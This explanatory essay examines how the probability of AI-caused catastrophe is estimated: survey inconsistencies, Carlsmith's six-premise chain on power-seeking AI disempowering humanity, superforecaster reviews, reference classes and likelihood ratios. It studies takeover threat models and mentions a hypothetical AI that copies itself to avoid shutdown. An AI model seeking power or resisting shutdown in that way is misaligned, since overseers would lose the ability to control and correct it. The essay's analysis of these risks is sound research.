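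That last result is good evidence against self-selection, but it also shows that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same typical figure as everyone else. For some of them, 5% may mean "unlikely but worth mentioning". In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi saw an apparent contradiction between respondents' probabilities and their stated concern, since a 10% chance of extinction would make him extremely concerned. When respondents rated 11 possible problems over the next thirty years, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern, while false information ranked first.

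AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

### How wording changes the answers

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so the true answer to the survey's second question can't be higher than the true answer to the first. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. This looks like the mistake that forecasters in Istanbul made about Poland, but the medians exaggerate the difference. People favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be chance.

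A comparison with another question gives stronger evidence of inconsistency. Nearly all respondents also imagined that machines outperformed people at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

That mean should have been at least as high as the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, because the category is broader and the question assumed such machines would arrive, which ought to raise the risk. It was probably lower partly because respondents saw four alternatives to disaster listed separately, which support theory predicts will lower the probability they give to disaster. Some respondents may also not have counted disempowerment as extremely bad.

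Estimates also vary with who answers. A 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the event began. The Harvard question was adapted from the first one in the AI Impacts survey. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the difference from that survey's results can't be attributed to any one cause.

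### Every task and every occupation

The survey's largest inconsistency concerns dates. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
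|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation. The milestone for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so no individual contradicted themselves, but two random groups with coherent beliefs should not differ like this.

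Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The task group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might make its dates somewhat earlier. The occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking of a hard case may have made its dates later. If so, it isn't clear which group answered better, since the task group may have overlooked difficult jobs and the occupation group may have given them too much weight.

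The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Part of the 69-year gap may also come from the analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. The year 2116 was 93 years away, well beyond the longest period most respondents using the second format had considered, so that date depended largely on the fitted curves.

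These inconsistencies affect risk estimates because many people think the danger depends on when such machines arrive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe soon after machines can do all human work, and no chance before then. The dates for tasks would imply a risk above 5% by 2100, and the dates for occupations would imply a risk below 5%. A premise chain would at least show which date the person had used.

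### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Answer format had a much larger effect on the public's estimates in surveys run by the 2022 existential risk tournament's organisers. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers first showed people ten familiar probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. People then gave their own estimates by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median answer for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

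The first answer is 600,000 times the second. The median for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format made the difference. Percentages may lead people to answer with whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths may lead them to give much smaller figures. A better experiment would show the same rare events as percentages to one group and as odds to another.

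Neither answer is obviously closer to the truth. The lower one implies that extinction by AI is only a third as likely as a random baby becoming president, and few people could explain why they would choose that ratio. Most of these respondents probably had no settled probability in mind before being asked.

It is less clear whether AI researchers would be as easily swayed. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest, even though they had presumably come across other examples of rare events. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test on researchers and superforecasters would be more convincing. The tournament's organisers plan to research better ways of eliciting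 very low probabilities, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

Stating likelihood ratios wouldn't remove this problem, because the calculation still needs a prior. If a person's evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 100, a prior of 2% becomes 67%, while a prior of 1 in 30 million becomes about 1 in 300,000. If the person chooses the prior by answering a survey question, the question's format affects the result far more than all the evidence does.

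### Estimates by named individuals

News stories often compare well-known people's estimates, although the estimates may be for different outcomes or time periods. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with another AI researcher, Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. It gives no deadline for either view. By July 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had given her p(doom) as 15%, but the term "p(doom)" does not by itself specify an outcome or a date. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% did have a deadline, 2070.

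The same belief can produce very different estimates depending on the deadline. If Carlsmith's original 5% were spread evenly over the years from 2021 to 2070, and the yearly risk then stayed constant, the cumulative risk would reach about 8% by 2100 and 65% after a thousand years. Different deadlines could easily account for the gap between estimates of 5% and 15%, but not for the gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's.

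People may also make different assumptions about efforts to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on an essay about AI risk compared this to an asteroid heading for Earth. The chance of an impact might be close to zero if we can count on someone diverting the asteroid, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to try. With AI, it is hard even to define the risk without such efforts, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Two people may both estimate the risk at 10% even though one assumes that safety work will continue as usual and the other assumes that it will stop.

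### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They contend that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events. Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. But none of these shows how likely we are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

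Probabilities can also be deduced from a reliable theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. The nearest equivalents for AI depend on assumptions, such as that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain. Even if that were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

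Narayanan and Kapoor think that appealing to subjective judgment only excuses forecasters from explaining their reasoning, because a good judgment would still need past cases or a theory behind it. They point out that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts' extinction estimates was 12%, at least 100 times the lower quartile of superforecasters' estimates, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

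A good track record can sometimes justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, but the essay argues that track records show almost nothing about skill at judging very unlikely events. For example, two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If they answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the logarithmic score would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better, and the Brier score would need about a trillion.

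Those numbers are so large because few of the questions concern rare events and because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of earning the higher logarithmic score. Researchers could therefore test this skill on rare events such as unusual weather. But as the essay also argues, skill at predicting one kind of event is weak evidence of skill at predicting a very different kind.

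Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People may become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, or take up forecasting because they worry about it. And because the logarithmic score penalizes forecasts of 0% so severely, someone with a range of estimates in mind has a reason to report a figure near the top of it. This last point is less persuasive, because a person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should answer about 5%, the average of the two, under any good scoring rule.

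Their objection is limited to public policy. They do not object to forecasting AI risk as research, and they welcome forecasts of measurable milestones. But they think a democratic government needs reasons it can defend before it imposes costly restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### Belief and plausibility

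Lohn shares much of this scepticism but proposes a different remedy in his May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. He recommends tools from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, that separate evidence for a catastrophe from evidence against it. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. In Lohn's example, a die has one starred face, two blank faces and three unseen faces, so the Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

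The difference between the two is ignorance. An expert can express all of this with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). If the expert has to give a single probability, Lohn calculates it as

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die this is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. The formula shows how people with very different probabilities could agree about part of the evidence. In the 2023 study of sceptics and worried participants, the sceptics began at 0.1% and the worried participants at 25%. If the sceptics' numbers were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the worried participants' were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the participants the extra question needed to check this.

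Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on which of two standard rules, Dempster's or Yager's, the analyst uses when the experts conflict.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
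| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule combines the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, lower than either, because it treats both experts as independent sources of evidence against catastrophe. That makes sense only if they started from even odds. If both had started at 1% and reached their estimates through separate evidence, Bayes's rule would give about 81%. A prior can therefore go unstated in Dempster's rule, while the stated-ratio method requires someone to write it down. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, and Lohn suggests a kind of averaging instead for such cases.

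He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He claims only that they communicate uncertainty better than probabilities do, not that they are more accurate. Experts could say how strong the evidence is on each side, as he wants them to, without learning any of the combination rules.

### Why decisions imply probabilities

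The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid guessing. AI Impacts describes policy decisions as implicit bets about the future, whether a government speeds up a technology or regulates it. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if no official names a probability.

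A rough estimate can be enough in this example, since someone who can only place the risk between 0.2% and 20% would still adopt the rule. Belief and Plausibility may not determine whether to adopt it, because a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The government would then need another principle for acting under ignorance.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned how they can be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked why governments should favour policies that help if the risk is negligible without checking that they also help if it is high. Judging whether a policy raises or lowers the risk may be easier than estimating the size of the risk, but it still requires a forecast about the same unprecedented event.

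Stating a risk as a number can also make disagreements easier to see. Khan described her 15% estimate as techno-optimism, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that people interpret the same figure very differently. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the person's estimate were about a thousand times lower. If Khan had just called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how much she and they differed. Karger told 80,000 Hours that participants in congressional hearings on AI take for granted that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is, which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

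Karger accepts part of the criticism, however. He thinks policymakers find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain what is driving the risk. American intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting but made little use of it, partly because decision-makers wanted the reasoning behind the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence with their probabilities. A survey median can't be explained this way, because thousands of people may have reached their answers for different reasons.

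## AI risk estimates built by multiplying premises

A premise chain, unlike a survey median, shows where its total comes from. The best-known chain for AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote for his employer, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The report splits the catastrophe into six premises. More than thirty other people have since assigned their own probabilities to these premises, which makes the report a rough test of how premise chains work for AI risk.

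### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report covers one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. Such systems would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Each premise concerns the period up to 2070 and is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

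1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
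6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%.

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and testing would probably expose many faults before release. For the fourth premise, he thought smaller accidents might serve as warnings, but he worried about the number of careless developers and was pessimistic about international coordination. He kept the fifth at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world.

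The product is a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, because one could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out other AI catastrophes, including those caused by people misusing AI systems that obey them.

Two of his doubts affect the total without appearing as premises. He thinks detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and the people he discusses the subject with most are unusually worried about it. He tried to allow for both when he chose the six probabilities. That is sensible, but readers can't tell how much he lowered the numbers, so those who disagree with the adjustment can't undo it.

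Raising the probabilities of Carlsmith's first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the overall probability to 10%, though no premise would rise by more than 12 percentage points. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind at the time. When he entered high-end figures for every premise, he got about 40%.

When Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022, he gave no new numbers for the premises. Readers can't tell which premises he had revised, so the later figure is closer to a holistic judgment than to the multiplied estimate it replaced.

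### Superforecasters on the same premises

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, and independently gave their probabilities. They then debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and made their last updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians with Carlsmith's own figures.

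| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Hard to make safe | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

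Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' running totals are still close after the fourth premise. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought the systems would go on to disempower humanity in 40% of such cases, and the superforecasters thought 5%. They also gave different estimates for the last premise, 95% and 40%, but Carlsmith points out that it is largely a question of ethics, and using his estimate would bring the superforecasters' product to only 0.5%. Anyone who wants to narrow the gap should therefore ask how governments and companies would respond to an enormous AI accident, which would not be clear from the totals alone.

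The superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the six premises. One person could not consistently hold all these views, because the medians for the first five premises multiply to 0.5%, and a catastrophe that requires all six can't be more probable than that. But a group's medians can be inconsistent even when each member's estimates are consistent.

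| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians of the two steps multiply to 1%, although the median forecaster gives the whole event 9%.

Some superforecasters may also have counted catastrophes in which one of the premises fails, which would make their overall estimate higher than the product of their premise probabilities. The public spreadsheet gives only medians for the final round, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fivefold gap each cause explains.

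### The individual answers

The spreadsheet lists each person's answers for the first round, where multiplying medians has the opposite effect. The medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9%. But if we multiply each person's answers separately, the median product is about 0.14% among the 20 people who answered for every premise. Their median overall estimate was 0.3%.

The product of the medians is so much higher because people doubt different premises. One superforecaster was certain that APS systems would be hard to make safe but gave the trillion dollars of damage a 0.001% chance. Another gave the damage a 37.5% chance and disempowerment 0.1%. A single very low answer makes that person's product tiny but hardly affects the group's median for that premise.

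The spreadsheet records a set of premises and an overall probability for each person, but 13 of the 21 gave an overall probability that matched their own product, allowing for rounding. They had apparently just done the multiplication, so their overall figures can't be used to check it against holistic judgment. The survey also asked people whether a direct estimate would have differed significantly from their product, and mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason it might.

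Only four people gave an overall figure that clearly differed from their product.

| Product of the six premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave overall estimates higher than the product of their premises, as we would expect if multiplying many premises gives totals that are too low. But in the top two rows, the overall estimate is identical to the person's answer on disempowerment. They may have misread that question as asking for the total chance of disempowerment rather than the chance given all the earlier premises. If so, the misreading explains the large gaps, and the evidence for a bias is very weak. For a fifth superforecaster, whose premises multiply to 0.0002%, the spreadsheet lists the overall estimate as "20% or around 0%".

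The dozen people who reviewed the report before the superforecasters also mostly gave overall estimates that matched the product of their premise probabilities. One exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

At the other extreme, the philosopher David Thorstad estimated the risk at 0.00002%. He and Kokotajlo gave similar probabilities that APS systems would be feasible (75% and 77%), and both put the last premise at 98%. But Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that such systems would be hard to make safe, compared with Kokotajlo's 75%, and a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, compared with Kokotajlo's 95%. These two steps account for most of the difference between their totals, which is a factor of about three million.

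### Catastrophe by 2070 and by 2200

In response to separate questions, the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of existing by 2070. If it did, they saw a 6% chance that losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 2.4%, compared with the 1% they gave for the six premises.

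The extra 130 years could account for this. If dangerous AI arrives in 2055, the question about 2070 covers 15 years of risk and the one about 2200 covers 145. Dividing the superforecasters' overall 1% by their 80% chance of APS systems implies a risk of 1.25% once such systems are feasible. At a constant yearly rate, that would grow to about 11% by 2200. The product of their medians gives a lower starting risk of 0.26%, which would grow to 2.5%. Their 6% lies between these two results, so it doesn't show that they were inconsistent.

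It is harder to explain why they thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. A system could be better than anyone at hacking and strategy without being generally intelligent, so both figures could be right, but Carlsmith leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. Using the 40% AGI figure for the first premise would halve the product.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record for such long-range questions. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate somewhat, because he would have become more worried if they had given high numbers.

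### Average risk and typical risk

The Future Fund, a charitable fund, ran an essay competition to test its views on AI. One entry also starts from the effect that low answers have on a product. Its survey asked 42 people about steps similar to Carlsmith's, but without his 2070 deadline. The usual ways of summarising their answers put the risk between 10% and 50%. The essay's best estimate is about 1.6%, and it concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

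The essay borrows a technique from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The technique uses the whole range of plausible probabilities for each step instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. A product is high only if every draw is high, so most products are low.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and for each step the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

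| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.8%, but the mean is 6.25%, and about two thirds of the mean comes from the top row. The superforecasters' individual products are just as skewed, with a median of 0.14% and a mean of 1.5%. Two of the 20 superforecasters account for four fifths of the total.

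Someone who doesn't know which row is true should use the mean, 6.25%, both as the probability of catastrophe and to decide how much to spend on prevention. The median is useful for describing how dangerous a typical case is. The essay recommends that funders try to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, for instance by studying whether people could stop an AI system that already had substantial resources. That is good advice, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe.

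The example also depends on the steps being independent. If their probabilities are either all 90% or all 10%, the mean rises to 33%, and half of the possible worlds are very dangerous. The essay's picture of catastrophe as a series of weighted coin tosses has the same weakness. Carlsmith tried a similar calculation with his own premises and warned that it misses some kinds of correlation. AI dangers could easily be correlated, since a world that is careless about testing AI systems may also respond badly to accidents.

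### Objections from Soares and Lifland

Carlsmith worried that using six premises might itself lower his estimate, so he added a version with three. He gave APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible, a 35% chance of being hard to make safe if so, and a 20% chance of then disempowering humanity catastrophically. Multiplied together, these again give about 5%. He didn't think the shorter version removed much bias, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

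Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, used the same three premises and got a very different answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and says that even this seems a bit too low. So the number of premises can't explain most of the disagreement. Soares thinks an AI system could wipe out humanity using little more than superior thinking, and that this ability may arrive abruptly. He argues that an AI 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't get 90% of the benefit. Carlsmith replies that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, yet the earliest ones flew only a few hundred feet and later ones improved gradually.

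Soares also objected to how Carlsmith's argument is structured. All six premises must hold for catastrophe to occur, so humanity escapes if any one of them fails. Soares thinks survival should be the outcome that requires many conditions, because he expects governments and companies to handle the problem badly even if making AI safe is not especially hard.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, compared the problem to a board game, where players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, or safe AI systems that stop dangerous ones from appearing. Lifland thought that people asking how to reach such a position would remember that every developer has to be kept in check, while people working through Carlsmith's premises would picture one dangerous system or group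 of systems. He also thought people would be reluctant to give the very high probabilities that a large number of developers may justify. His own probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30%.

The same beliefs can lead to both kinds of total. Suppose ten companies can build APS systems, each has a 10% chance of releasing one that seeks power, and the world has a 40% chance of losing control if any of them does.

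- A person who pictures a single company releasing a dangerous system multiplies 10% by 40% and gets a risk of 4%.
- A person who asks what safety requires notices that all ten companies must succeed. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one fails, and the risk is 26%.

As in the earlier example of ten routes to disaster, the higher figure is right only if the failures are independent. If all ten companies use the same safety method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the risk is still 4%.

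Carlsmith's report does include positive versions of his argument, with premises such as a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible and a 60% chance that they won't be especially hard to make safe. Together, the premises imply a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But he got their probabilities by subtracting his original ones from 100%, and any one premise being true is still enough for safety, so the positive versions don't answer Soares's and Lifland's objection.

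In his reply to Lifland, Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about reaching a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems. He resisted estimating the overall chance of a good future, because that would mean accounting for AI misuse, disappointing but survivable outcomes, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

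Similar arguments had begun in the comments as soon as Carlsmith posted his draft report online. Rob Bensinger objected to the result itself, arguing that someone who carefully studies a true claim shouldn't end up about 95% confident that it is false unless something is wrong with the method. Carlsmith answered that high confidence in humanity's survival is not suspicious in itself, and that one has to look at the arguments for each premise. He also doubted that many critics would accept his six probabilities and reject only multiplying them.

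The reviews support him on that last point. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all criticized the method, but when they used it they got 77%, 44% and 30%. It may have lowered their estimates somewhat, as it apparently did for Kokotajlo, but it didn't stop worried people from reaching high ones.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

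- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The risk is the chance that all four things that could save us fail, with each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of saving us, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

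Cappelen and colleagues use the same arithmetic as Carlsmith, because catastrophe again requires every obstacle to fail. But his product is a lower bound on the risk, whereas any way to survive that they overlooked would make the true risk lower than their estimate. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their paper, welcomes this reversal of the usual approach, which takes survival for granted and estimates how likely a catastrophe is.

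The time span is also much longer than Carlsmith's. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues explain that they are considering possible failure over thousands of years, a period in which they think even nation states might cause an extinction-level catastrophe. Their survival stories therefore have to hold for that long. A ban on AI research with a 99% chance of surviving each decade has only a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

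### Reference classes instead of steps

All of these chains rely on judgments about steps that nobody has observed. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff instead collected reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and measured how often those events ended badly. The table shows his weighted averages for extinction in three of the classes.

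| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species, such as humans | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 3.9% | 2.8% |

The choice of class and the choice of average both greatly affect the result. In the top row, the arithmetic mean is about 13 times the geometric mean, for much the same reason that the mean and median differed in the four-step example.

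No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the figures in the bottom row depend on a statistical assumption. Freitas-Groff uses a standard one that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. With ten threatening inventions and no extinctions, the next one has a 4.5% chance of killing everyone under this assumption (0.5 divided by 11). The record itself rules out very little, since people would have had a 1% chance of surviving all ten inventions even if each had carried a 37% risk.

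Freitas-Groff's prior for extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. For AGI's control over the resources humans now have, the range is 5 to 60%. This second range is an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover, so 20% could mean that AI systems will certainly control a fifth of everything or that they have a one in five chance of controlling it all. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two ranges.

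Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows what a person has to believe to get a high or low number. For example, people who think AI will be to humans as humans have been to other animals should be more worried than those who compare it with asteroids. He chose and weighted the classes using his own judgment, and he presents the results only as a starting point. He suggests that people then consider the arguments about AI one at a time, estimate the odds ratio each implies, and update on it.

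## AI risk estimates that state or imply likelihood ratios

Few people have updated a prior on the arguments about AI one at a time, as Freitas-Groff suggests. But anyone who says how their estimate would change if some event happened has implied a likelihood ratio for that event. The Forecasting Research Institute collected hundreds of these conditional forecasts in its 2023 study of sceptics and worried participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

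### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Some people who read about the 2022 tournament had suspected that its superforecasters never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 worried participants (mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views.

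The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. If each median is treated as one person's estimate, these changes imply likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 3/4 for everything that happened in those eight weeks, including events unrelated to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of the political response to recent AI progress.

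The final medians are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830, which differ by a factor of roughly 200, down from about 330 at the start.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of this gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists matched what the other side had written about its own views. For example, the worried participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard.

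### How the study scored a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these. The organisers developed the most promising ones into four more rigorous questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the risk of an AI catastrophe if it happened. The organisers could then calculate the risk if it didn't happen, because the two conditional risks, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the participant's current estimate.

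Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. Her estimate must then be 15.7% if it doesn't happen.

The study ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

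H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is the penalty a person expects to receive under the logarithmic score. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0 and 100%. The value of a question is then

value = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(if yes) + P(no) × H(if no)]

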